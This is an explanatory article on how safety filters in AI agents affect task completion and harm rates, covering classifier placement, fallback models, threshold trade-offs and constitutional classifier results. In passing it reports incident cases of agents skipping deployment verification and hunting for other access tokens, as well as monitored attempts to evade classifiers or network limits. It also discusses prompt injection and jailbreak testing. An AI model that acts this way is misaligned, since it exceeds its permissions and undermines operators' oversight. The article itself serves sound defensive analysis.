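# How changing an AI agent's safety filters changes its task completion and harm rates

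## What safety filters do inside an AI agent, and what it means to change one

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. Software called the harness passes context to the model, runs its tool calls and handles errors. Companies that offer agents usually add safety filters (or guardrails), which are components outside the main model that can block, alter or reroute its inputs, outputs or actions. The most common kind is a safety classifier, a model trained to label content as allowed or disallowed.

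A company can change an agent's filters without retraining the model or renaming the product, and the agent may then behave differently. It may stop halfway through a legitimate task it used to finish, or run a destructive command that the old filter blocked. Two rates measure these effects. The task completion rate is the share of legitimate tasks that the model and filters together finish correctly. The residual harm rate is the share of runs in which a harmful action still happens with the filter in place.

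### Where a filter can act

Take an invented case. A shop's login service broke after a software update, and an engineer asks an agent to find out why and fix it. The agent reads the error logs, looks through the source code, searches the web for the error message, edits a file, runs the tests, deploys the repaired version and writes a short report. On Foundry, its platform for building agents, Microsoft offers filters at four points in such a run: the user's input, the tool call that the agent proposes, the response that the tool returns, and the final output. (A separate Microsoft specification cuts the run into eight points, with checks at startup and shutdown among them, but four are enough to follow the login repair.)

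An input filter checks the engineer's request before the model answers. In many agents, this check happens at every step of the run, because each step sends the model a new request with the conversation so far attached. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) says that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs automated safety checks on every request to its model Fable 5. By the tenth step, the text being checked includes log lines, source code and web pages that the engineer didn't write.

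Those logs and web pages are tool results, and a filter can check them separately before the agent reads them. The usual worry is prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page to redirect the agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that scans file contents, fetched pages and shell output for this. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, if content looks like an attempted hijack, the scanner lets it through with a warning telling the agent to treat it as suspect and return to what the user asked for.

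Auto mode also has an action filter, a classifier that checks a proposed tool call before it runs. Reading logs and searching code skip the classifier because they change nothing, and edits to files inside the project folder skip it because the engineer can review them later. Shell commands, web fetches and calls to outside services go to the classifier. Two cases that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log could easily happen during the deployment step of the login repair. In one, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with a flag that skips verification. In the other, an agent hit an authentication error and searched configuration files for other access tokens. Auto mode should block both actions.

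The classifier behind this action filter receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something, and removes tool results because injected text arrives there. The classifier therefore lacks some context. For example, if the engineer never named a particular server, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a query or made it up.

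The last point where a filter can act is the output. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that scores an answer after every token (a word or piece of a word) for how likely the full answer is to be harmful. Once the score passes a set limit, the system cuts the answer off. An agent's output includes its tool calls, so the system can cut off a command partway through. Bricken and colleagues warn developers to discard the unreadable fragment that remains.

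Placing filters gets more complicated when an agent hands work to other agents. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer (*Guardrails and human review*). A helper agent that reads the shop's logs could run without either, unless the developer attaches a check to its tools. Claude Code runs its classifier when one agent delegates work to another and again when the results come back.

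### A filter's block and a model's refusal

Suppose the login repair stops at step nine. Either a filter blocked the request or the main model declined it, which is called a model refusal. The two look much the same to the engineer, but the difference matters a lot for predicting the effect of a filter change. Changing the filters can quickly increase or eliminate blocks, but model refusals should persist because they come from the model's training.

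Blocks by a classifier and refusals by the model can be hard to tell apart in logs, and Anthropic has given two different descriptions of how its API (the interface through which other software calls its models) labels them. In June 2026, Bricken and colleagues wrote that both come back with the stop reason "refusal", and that a separate category field names the classifier responsible for a block. A more recent guide, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, says that only classifier blocks get that stop reason, while the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text, like any completed answer. A developer who counts "refusal" stop reasons would therefore count both blocks and model refusals under the June description, but only blocks under the later one.

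Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five values for the category field: cybersecurity, biology, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and general harms. The field stays empty when a refusal fits none of them, so an empty field is weak evidence that the model itself declined.

The API doesn't treat a block as an error, which can mislead anyone measuring reliability. A block returns HTTP status 200, the web's standard code for success, and a blocked item in a batch job is marked "succeeded", so monitoring that watches for failed requests doesn't detect it. Other toolkits distinguish these events more clearly. Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, has separate stop reasons for a guardrail's intervention, filtered content and a refusal by a streaming classifier.

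### What can follow a block

The simplest outcome of a block is that the run ends. The engineer loses a few seconds if the filter blocks the first message, but a block after the agent has edited the code and before it has deployed the fix leaves the job half done, and someone has to work out what state the service is in.

Auto mode in Claude Code is meant to avoid this by giving the agent feedback. When an action is blocked, the agent receives a tool result with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. Anthropic says a false alarm then leads to a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another way. That is plausible when a blocked shell command has a safer equivalent, but less so when the blocked action is the task itself. If the engineer wants the fix on the live service and the filter blocks production deployments, the agent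 has no alternative.

A filter can also leave the decision to a person. In OpenAI's toolkit, a developer can mark a tool as needing approval. The run then pauses, saves its state and resumes once someone has approved or rejected the call. When feedback fails, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a rule that Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* repeated in August 2026. In an unattended run there is nobody to ask, so the process stops. The same filter, with the same accuracy, can therefore cause a failed task where it would have caused only a short delay if someone had been available.

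The remaining possibility is fallback, in which the system sends the blocked request to another, usually less capable, model. On Anthropic's API the developer has to ask for this on each request; otherwise the block stands. Fallback has odd consequences for a long task:

- For about an hour after a switch, later requests in the same conversation generally go straight to the fallback model, whether or not they would have triggered the filter.
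- The fallback model normally can't read the first model's reasoning, which the API drops, so it picks up the job from the visible text.
- If several agents share a session, only the agent that hit the block changes model.
- When the fallback model is overloaded or past its usage limit, the user gets the original block after all.

A run may therefore start on one model and end on another. Bricken and colleagues warn developers that statistics filed under the requested model will be wrong whenever a fallback occurs.

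### Adding, replacing and retuning

A filter configuration consists of the filters in use, their versions, thresholds and placement, and what happens after a filter blocks something. It can change in three ways.

Adding a filter means putting one where there was none. On Foundry, for instance, if a guardrail covers only the user's input and the final output, a developer can add a control that scans tool calls. Replacing a filter means swapping it for another, which happens on Foundry whenever a developer gives an agent its own guardrail, because that guardrail fully overrides the one on the underlying model. Any protection missing from the new guardrail stops applying to that agent, which might surprise a developer who thought the new guardrail was an extra layer.

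Retuning keeps the filter but changes its settings. A Foundry customer can set a violence filter to flag only the most severe content, or to flag everything from low severity upward. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, Claude Code's action filter blocks pushes to a company's code repositories other than the one in use until someone lists them as trusted. Customers can retune filters too, so two companies running the same release of the same agent may have quite different filter settings.

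A filter can make two kinds of error. A false block (false positive) stops legitimate content, and a miss (false negative) lets harmful content or a harmful action through. Many classifiers produce a score, and the system blocks any item that scores above a threshold, *t*. The false block rate is the share of legitimate items that score above *t*, and the miss rate is the share of harmful items that score at or below *t*. If *t* is lowered, misses can only fall or stay the same, while false blocks can only rise or stay the same. Raising *t* has the opposite effect, so moving the threshold can't reduce both error rates at once. A replacement classifier scores the items differently, so it can improve both rates or worsen both.

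Claude Code's action filter has two passes, starting with a quick one that leans toward blocking. A slower second pass uses written-out reasoning to reconsider only the actions the first pass flagged. This removes most of the false blocks but also lets a few more dangerous actions through.

These error rates describe only the filter, whereas completion and harm rates describe the whole system. A false block may make the agent retry once or fail the entire task, depending on what happens next. A miss causes harm only if the agent attempts something harmful. Because the filter checks the agent many times during one task, a small false block rate per check can become a large one per task.

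### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign. It calls this band of requests the safety margin. Classifiers make mistakes, but fewer of those mistakes let a dangerous request through when the blocking boundary is set well within the range of harmless requests. The margin also limits the effect of weak jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a system past its safeguards, because a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary reaches requests that are probably benign.

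Anthropic has published the four categories of cybersecurity request that its classifiers for Fable 5 should tell apart. In the table, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a software vulnerability.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, theft of data, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, authentication bypass, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
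| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, log analysis, patching, secure coding, reverse engineering of malware | Allow; a block is probably a false positive |

The safety margin overlaps heavily with low-risk dual use and extends into benign use. The login repair consists of benign tasks: log analysis, debugging and a patch. But if the agent suspects that the service now accepts badly formed login tokens and builds one to check, that step looks like an authentication bypass, two rows up, when seen out of context. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful work in the high-risk category differ in who is doing it and under what authorization, and a classifier that has only the text of a request can rarely establish either.

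A false block can therefore be deliberate. When the classifier stops an engineer from scanning her own public server, Anthropic may regard the margin as working as designed, but she has still lost a legitimate task. When measuring what happens to agents, both deliberate and mistaken blocks count as false, because both stop legitimate work. A published false positive rate may well count only the mistaken ones, so two such rates aren't comparable unless we know what each company counted as benign.

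Whether finding a given vulnerability counts as high-risk or low-risk also depends on what other widely available models can do, so a competitor's release could change a request's category even if the request, the model and the classifier stay the same.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Much of the evidence on filter changes comes from two products that Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5 is for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both run on the same underlying model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also reported, but they have different filters.

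Fable 5 has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). At launch, when a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. The cybersecurity safeguard has two stages, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, which drew on the model's system card (the safety and capability report published with a release). The first stage checks the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, for signs of misuse. A classifier then makes the final decision on whatever the first stage flagged.

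Descriptions of Mythos 5 differ slightly. The launch announcement says safeguards are lifted "in some areas", while Anthropic's developer guide, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, says the model ships without any of Fable 5's classifiers. "Fewer filters" is the safer reading, and Anthropic described it that way in its post about the redeployment. The company also planned a setup for biology researchers that would remove the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cybersecurity filters, which would make at least three filter configurations for a single model.

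Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that in the remaining sessions Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5. The equal performance follows almost directly from the design, because the same model handles the whole session when nothing is blocked. But the 5% is an average over every kind of user, and there's no reason to expect it to hold for an agent that works mainly on authentication code.

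Anthropic has also changed Fable 5's safety filters since launch. When the model returned on July 1 after a suspension, Anthropic introduced a new cybersecurity classifier, which it acknowledged flags routine coding and debugging more often. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later adjustment to the biology classifier to block fewer benign requests.

Comparing Mythos 5 with Fable 5 is close to an experiment, because the model is the same and the filters differ. Comparisons based on ordinary use fall short of that, because vetted security teams give Mythos 5 different work from what the public gives Fable 5.

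People decide how far to trust an agent largely from its reliability record, the measured history of its successes, failures and harms. Suppose the login-repair agent has run on Fable 5 for three months, finished nearly all its jobs and damaged nothing. The model may never have attempted anything destructive, or it may have done so occasionally and been stopped by the action filter each time. If one of the filters then changes, it is unclear how much of the trust the agent earned under the old configuration carries over to the new one.

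## The arithmetic of blocks over many steps

An agent repairing a login service may pass dozens of filter checks before it deploys anything. Let $f$ be the chance that a filter falsely blocks any one legitimate check, and suppose for now that blocks are independent, so a block at one step makes a block at the next neither more nor less likely. The agent gets through one check with probability $1-f$, through two with probability $(1-f)^2$, and through a task of $n$ checks with probability

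$$(1-f)^n$$

If a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of legitimate steps ($f$ = 0.5%), about 61% of legitimate 100-step tasks ($n$ = 100) run without a false block, and the other 39% are interrupted at least once. The table gives the share of tasks with no false block for other values of $f$ and $n$.

| False block rate per check | 10 checks | 50 checks | 100 checks | 500 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
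| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 61% | 8% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | about 0% |

The damage from false blocks depends roughly on $fn$, the expected number of false blocks per task, so doubling the length of a task does about as much damage as doubling the error rate. For 95% of 100-check tasks to run without a false block, a filter could falsely block only about one check in 2,000. An agent that works well on short tasks may therefore become very frustrating on long ones, even with the same model and filter. Because $n$ counts checks rather than steps, a developer who starts scanning tool results as well as tool calls roughly doubles it.

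The formula also shows why it matters whether a published false positive rate is per run or per check. *DreamGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for agents, counts a safe run as a false positive if the filter intervenes even once. For runs with 50 checks, a 5% per-run rate corresponds to about 0.1% per check. Someone who mistook the 5% for a per-check rate would expect interruptions in 92% of safe runs.

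### Blocks come in clusters

Independence between steps is a poor assumption for real agents. A cybersecurity classifier is unlikely to flag any step of a spreadsheet task but could flag many steps of a job on authentication code. Flagged text also stays in the conversation, so a log line that triggers the classifier at step ten can trigger it again at step eleven.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the July successor to Opus 4.8, reports results for Opus 5 and Fable 5 running with their classifiers on Frontier-Bench v0.1, a set of 74 hard command-line tasks in areas such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proofs. Each model attempted each task five times, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. The classifiers flagged 5% of Opus 5's API calls, in 4% of its trials, and 42% of Fable 5's calls, in 26% of its trials. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these blocks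 were false, but presumably most were, because the tasks are ordinary science and engineering.

If the classifiers had flagged 5% of calls independently, a trial of 50 calls would have had a 92% chance of at least one block. Only 4% of trials had one. Anthropic doesn't report how many calls a trial took, but the flags can't have been independent at any trial length, because even with one call per trial, 5% of trials would have had a block. Fable 5's trials with blocks made up 26% of its trials and contained at least 42% of its calls, so on average they had at least twice as many calls as its other trials. Longer trials may have led to more blocks, or the switch to a weaker model may have made trials longer.

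All this assumes that the percentages refer to all calls, but Anthropic's wording could also mean 5% and 42% of the calls within the affected trials. For Fable 5, that would be about 11% of all calls if trials were equally long. Independent blocks at that rate would leave 74% of trials unaffected only if a typical trial had two or three calls, which is far too few for tasks like these. For Opus 5, it would be about 0.2% of all calls, which fits independent blocks quite well if trials averaged around 20 calls. So the evidence for clustering is strong for Fable 5 on either reading, but for Opus 5 it depends on what Anthropic meant.

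Other tests of Fable 5 suggest which tasks are blocked most. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports fallback rates that vary by benchmark and reach 100% on ProgramBench, where an agent is given a compiled program and must write source code with the same behavior. This task probably resembles reverse engineering closely enough to trigger a cybersecurity classifier. When Anthropic changed the classifier in July, performance fell on coding-heavy work but was essentially unchanged on professional-services tasks, according to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*.

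When false blocks cluster in a few tasks, more tasks avoid them entirely. Suppose the average rate is still 0.5% and each task still has 100 checks, but all the false blocks fall on the one task in twenty that is sensitive, at a rate of 10% per check. Then 95% of tasks meet no false block, instead of 61%, while the sensitive 5% almost always meet one. Using the average rate in $(1-f)^n$ therefore underestimates the share of all tasks that avoid false blocks and greatly overestimates that share for sensitive tasks. An engineer whose agent works only on login services may find that nearly all her tasks are sensitive.

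### From blocks to completed tasks

A run that meets a false block can still succeed, so the task completion rate $C$ is a weighted sum:

$$C = p_{\text{clear}}\,c_{\text{clear}} + p_{\text{recovered}}\,c_{\text{recovered}} + p_{\text{fallback}}\,c_{\text{fallback}}$$

Each $p$ is a share of legitimate runs, and each $c$ is the completion rate within that share. Clear runs have no false blocks. In recovered runs, the original model continues past the block, and in fallback runs another model takes over. The remaining runs stop at the block and add nothing to the overall completion rate.

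In the simplest case, every blocked run stops, and blocks are equally likely in runs that would have succeeded and runs that would have failed. The completion rate is then the unfiltered rate times the share of runs that aren't blocked. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports figures that fit this almost exactly. Its agent completed 61.87% of safe tasks without a filter and 45.15% with one that falsely stopped 26.76% of them. The calculation gives 61.87% × (1 − 0.2676) = 45.3%.

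The match is looser for coding agents. *AgentGuard* (2026) added a filter to Claude Code and found wrongful refusals in 58 of 300 runs, or 19.3%. Completion of benign tasks fell from 49% to 42%, while the simple calculation gives 39.5%. The agent may have recovered from some of the refusals, but the confidence interval for the change in completion runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 3, so the difference from the calculated figure could easily be chance. A 19% false block rate needn't lower completion by 19 points, because about half of the runs failed without the filter too, and blocking a run that would have failed anyway doesn't change the completion rate.

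Letting the agent recover from false blocks can undo most of their compounding effect. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer's interface, the filter returns a short explanation with each block, and the agent proposes a different action from the same state. The run fails only if the filter rejects every proposal within a fixed budget. Suppose the agent gets three more tries after each block, each with a 50% chance of approval. A false block then ends the run one time in eight, and the share of 100-check tasks that get through rises from 61% to 94%. But a 50% chance is optimistic if the filter objects to the task itself.

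The effect of a block is harder to estimate when a fallback model takes over. On Frontier-Bench, Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as its fallback earned a mean reward (the average score over all attempts) of 33.7%, while Opus 4.8 alone earned 18.7%. If the 26% of Fable 5 trials with a block scored like Opus 4.8 overall, the other 74% must have averaged about 39%. If Fable 5 would also have averaged 39% on the blocked trials, the classifiers lowered its score by about five points. Opus 5 scored 44.4% in the same setup, so part of its lead over Fable 5 could come from having fewer blocks.

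The five-point estimate would be right only if the blocked trials were a random sample, and they almost certainly weren't. They are concentrated in certain topics, where a model may be unusually good or bad. They are also likely to be longer. If each check has a 0.5% chance of a false block, a 10-check task has a 5% chance of being falsely blocked and a 200-check task has a 63% chance. Long tasks tend to be hard, so many of the blocked runs would have failed without any filter. If the blocked Frontier-Bench trials were so hard that the fallback runs averaged 10%, the unblocked trials averaged 42%. If they were easy and the fallback runs averaged 30%, the unblocked trials averaged 35%. We can't tell from these averages what Fable 5 would have scored on the blocked trials.

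Comparing blocked runs with clear ones overstates how many failures the filter caused, because some were due to the difficulty of the tasks. Dropping the blocked runs from the score doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves a different and probably easier set of tasks. A clean estimate requires running the same tasks with the filter on and off.

### Harmful actions that get through

*LatentRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in company workflows, defines residual risk as the share of risky runs in which the filter allows the final policy-violating action or fails to correct it adequately. That is a miss rate, $m$, measured over risky runs only. To get the residual harm rate $H$ over all runs, multiply it by $a$, the share of runs in which the agent attempts something harmful:

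$$H = a \times m$$

If an agent attempts a harmful action in one run in 1,000 and its filter misses 10% of those attempts, harm occurs in one run in 10,000. An agent that attempts harm in one run in 10,000 and has no filter has the same harm rate. If the first agent's filter is replaced with one that misses 50%, its harm rate rises fivefold. The original harm rate isn't enough to predict this increase, because it was the same for both agents. Predicting the effect of a filter change requires the number of harmful attempts, including those the filter stopped.

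The formula assumes one attempt per run. If an agent or an attacker keeps trying, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts gets through is $1-(1-m)^k$. With a miss rate $m$ of 10% and ten attempts, that is 65%. Feedback after a block helps a legitimate task recover, but it can also raise this chance by prompting a misdirected agent to try another route.

Successful attacks also tend to cluster in a few scenarios. Anthropic tested Opus 5 in 40 coding scenarios against Shade, an automated prompt-injection attacker built by the security company Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts per scenario. With the model's extended thinking on and no added safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. If these successes were independent, about 27 of the 40 scenarios would have had at least one, but only 13 did. When Anthropic turned on probes that scan tool results, the success rate fell to 0.18%.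 At that rate, independent successes would have affected about 12 scenarios, but only 4 were affected. The probes stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but the remaining successes came from a few scenarios where Shade could succeed repeatedly.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. For Mythos 5, the probes reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. This may well be noise, but a company could make the same filter look helpful or harmful by reporting only one of the two numbers.

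Adding a second filter should reduce misses. If either filter can block an action and each misses 10% of harmful actions, both miss only 1% when their errors are independent. If the second filter misses half of what the first misses, the combined miss rate is 5%. If it misses exactly the same actions, the rate stays at 10%. A second filter can also increase false blocks, since two filters that each block 1% of legitimate actions together block up to 2%.

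Requiring both filters to agree before blocking anything reverses the effect. With the same error rates and independent errors, false blocks fall to 0.01% and misses rise to 19%. Anthropic's two-stage cybersecurity safeguard is closer to this design, since its first stage only selects traffic for a second classifier to examine. A company that reports adding a second classifier may therefore have increased or reduced false blocks, depending on how it combined the two.

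Anthropic argues that the two layers of auto mode "fail independently" because the probes act on incoming data and the action classifier acts on outgoing tool calls. In a test with 129 browser scenarios and ten attempts at each, attacks on Opus 4.8 with extended thinking succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.08% of the time with both layers, which is one success in 1,290 attempts. The layers together missed only about 0.25% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. This is impressive protection, but it doesn't establish independence, because two independent layers that each miss 5% would produce the same figure as one very good layer and one that contributes nothing. Results for each layer alone would be needed to determine which is the case. Checking at different points should help, but an injected instruction that closely resembles the user's task could plausibly get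 past both layers.

### Moving the threshold or replacing the classifier

Each threshold on a classifier gives a pair of error rates, and plotting the pairs for all thresholds gives the classifier's trade-off curve. Changing the threshold moves the system along this curve, while replacing the classifier moves it to a different curve. The table below compares two invented classifiers. Their scores follow bell curves, with harmful items averaging three standard deviations above legitimate ones on classifier A and four on classifier B.

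| False block rate per check | 100-check tasks with no false block | Misses, classifier A | Misses, classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 9% | 1% |
| 1% | 37% | 25% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 54% | 18% |

A company using classifier A at a 1% false block rate can make its agent much more usable by raising the threshold, but the classifier will then miss more than half of harmful actions. Switching to classifier B at a 0.1% false block rate improves both rates, letting 90% of long tasks run without a false block and reducing the share of harmful actions missed from 25% to 18%. Setting B's false block rate at 5% instead would cut misses to 1% but make long tasks nearly impossible. A better classifier can therefore make an agent less reliable if the company uses the whole improvement to catch more harm.

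If both error rates fall on the same traffic, something other than the threshold must have changed. If one falls and the other rises, an outsider can't tell whether the threshold or something else changed. Changing the classifier's input can also produce this second pattern. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* found that giving filters the agent's camera image reduced false alarms and let more attacks through.

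The change from Fable 5's cybersecurity filter to Opus 5's appears to improve the trade-off. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says Anthropic expects the new classifiers to intervene about 85% less often, and the share of Frontier-Bench trials with a block was also about 85% lower for Opus 5. Anthropic reports that the new classifiers flag nearly the same share of harmful requests and block far fewer defensive coding tasks.

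But Anthropic also changed what the filter is supposed to block. Opus 5 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's filter blocks, but still not in compiled programs. Some requests that used to be correctly blocked therefore now count as legitimate work. Some of the improvement comes from that decision and some may come from a classifier that separates the categories better, but the published comparison doesn't distinguish the two. An engineer checking her own code gets the same result either way. For anyone worried about attackers who have the source code, the new filter is more permissive, whatever its error rates.

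### Why most blocks can be false

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong most of the times it blocks something, because harmful actions are rare. Anthropic's internal monitoring of Opus 5 found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, along with rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Take 0.01% as the rate of harmful actions and imagine 1,000 tasks of 100 actions each, for 100,000 actions in total. Ten are harmful. A classifier that misses 10% of harmful actions and falsely blocks 0.5% of legitimate ones would produce these counts:

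| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Legitimate actions | 500 | 99,490 | 99,990 |

Of the 509 blocks, 500 are false, or 98%. If the errors were independent, 39% of the tasks would meet at least one. The classifier is nonetheless right about 99.5% of all actions and stops nine of the ten harmful ones. For a harmful share $p$, the share of blocks that are correct is

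$$\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m)+(1-p)f}$$

Security engineers have long known this as the base-rate fallacy. A lecture from the University of Texas at Austin's *Intrusion Detection* describes a detector with 90% accuracy on traffic that is 1% attacks, where about 92% of alarms are false. It also warns that frequent false alarms can lead people to disable or ignore the system. The same could happen with an agent's filter, especially if a person has to review every blocked action and finds that 49 out of 50 are harmless.

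A filter can be worth using even when most of its blocks are false. Accepting 500 interruptions may be reasonable if the nine harmful actions it stopped would have deleted production databases, but probably isn't if they would have caused a few minutes of cleanup. The share of false blocks also depends on how often the agent attempts harmful actions. If the agent becomes safer and attempts one harmful action instead of ten, that share rises from 98% to 99.8%, even though the classifier's error rates haven't changed.

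Axelsson (1999) argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance, and that most alarms are worth acting on only if that rate falls to around one in 100,000. In the example above, that rate would produce about one false block among the 100,000 actions, so nine of every ten blocks would be correct and 99.9% of the tasks would run without interruption.

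## Tests of filters on their own

Calculating the effects of a filter's blocks and misses requires its false block rate and its miss rate. Most published values for these rates come from static tests. Researchers collect prompts, answers or recorded agent runs, label each one as harmful or legitimate, and compare the filter's classifications with the labels. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat because no agent has to run.

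Papers often report the results as accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the labels, or as F1, which combines both kinds of error into a score between 0 and 1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of harmful items the filter caught, $FP$ the number of legitimate items it flagged, and $FN$ the number of harmful items it missed. Either score can mislead someone choosing a filter for an agent. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several filters on proposed tool calls from a prompt-injection benchmark. Qwen3-Guard, a content filter, had an accuracy of 71.1% and an F1 of zero. It caught none of the unsafe calls, and its accuracy was that high only because most of the calls were safe. In another of the team's comparisons, AgentDoG, a filter built for agents, recognized 98.8% of unsafe actions but only 26.5% of safe ones, so it would block almost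 three-quarters of an agent's legitimate actions.

F1 also depends on how much of the test set is harmful. A filter that misses 10% of harmful items and flags 5% of legitimate ones has an F1 of 0.92 if half the items are harmful, but 0.004 if only one in 10,000 is. Its error rates are the same in both cases, which makes them more useful than F1 for predicting how a filter will affect an agent.

### How constitutional classifiers are built

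Anthropic's constitutional classifiers have some of the most detailed public tests of any filter. Sharma and colleagues start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to block and allow. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes school chemistry and the properties of household products.

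A version of Claude trained to be helpful but not to refuse then writes requests that cover both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It then trains two language models as classifiers on all the examples and a pool of ordinary harmless text. The input classifier reads the prompt, and the output classifier scores the answer as the guarded model produces it.

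Including the harmless list improved detection of jailbreaks by more than 40%. The team sets its thresholds to keep false blocks under a cap, so a classifier that recognizes harmless chemistry can use a stricter threshold without exceeding the cap.

The team tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false blocks. The false-block rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. It could reach at most 5% on single-turn WildChat prompts and rise by at most 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look suspicious. None of the three sets consists of agent runs, so the thresholds reflect how many false blocks are tolerable in a chat.

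Sharma and colleagues also checked whether the output classifier stops answers early enough. The two classifiers blocked 96.7% of about 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. In 117 cases, the output classifier flagged the answer only after harmful information had appeared. A test that scores only complete answers would have counted those cases as successes.

### Results for the first generation

The two headline results from 2025 come from different systems. The first was a prototype filter that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered red-teamers, people who try to break a system's safeguards, up to $15,000 for getting detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that worked on all ten. But the prototype blocked about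 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would make it useless for almost any agent.

The second system covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. It cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%. A different system withstood the 3,000 hours of human attacks.

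Sharma and colleagues also used the improved method to rebuild the filter for the prototype's original subject matter. The new filter had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on production traffic, and attacks replayed from the red-teaming program succeeded less often against it than against the prototype. Rebuilding the filter therefore removed most of the blocks without any apparent loss of protection, though the comparison somewhat favors the new version because red-teamers had designed their attacks against the old one.

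### The 2026 redesign

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the prompt because some answers look harmful only next to the question. This larger classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair, so the team added a first stage that uses little compute, reads every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger second stage. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it doesn't block anything.

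In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations. It adds almost no computation because the model has already produced those activations. The probe sent about 5.5% of production traffic to the second stage, a classifier trained from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguard similarly uses an activation check followed by a classifier.

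The two stages also complement each other. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's than two such classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, at the same false block rate on WildChat. These results are direct evidence that the two stages' errors are at least partly independent, which Anthropic's test of auto mode's two layers didn't provide.

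The table compares four systems from the redesign. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Compute, relative to last generation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
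| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage, without probe | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final version's overhead at about 1% of the compute used to run the model, which is a large saving. Refusals fell by about a third compared with the last-generation system in the table. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a larger drop by comparing their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older figure is for the chemical-weapons classifiers. Switching from the two-stage version without a probe to the final version would save compute but increase refusals by nearly 40%.

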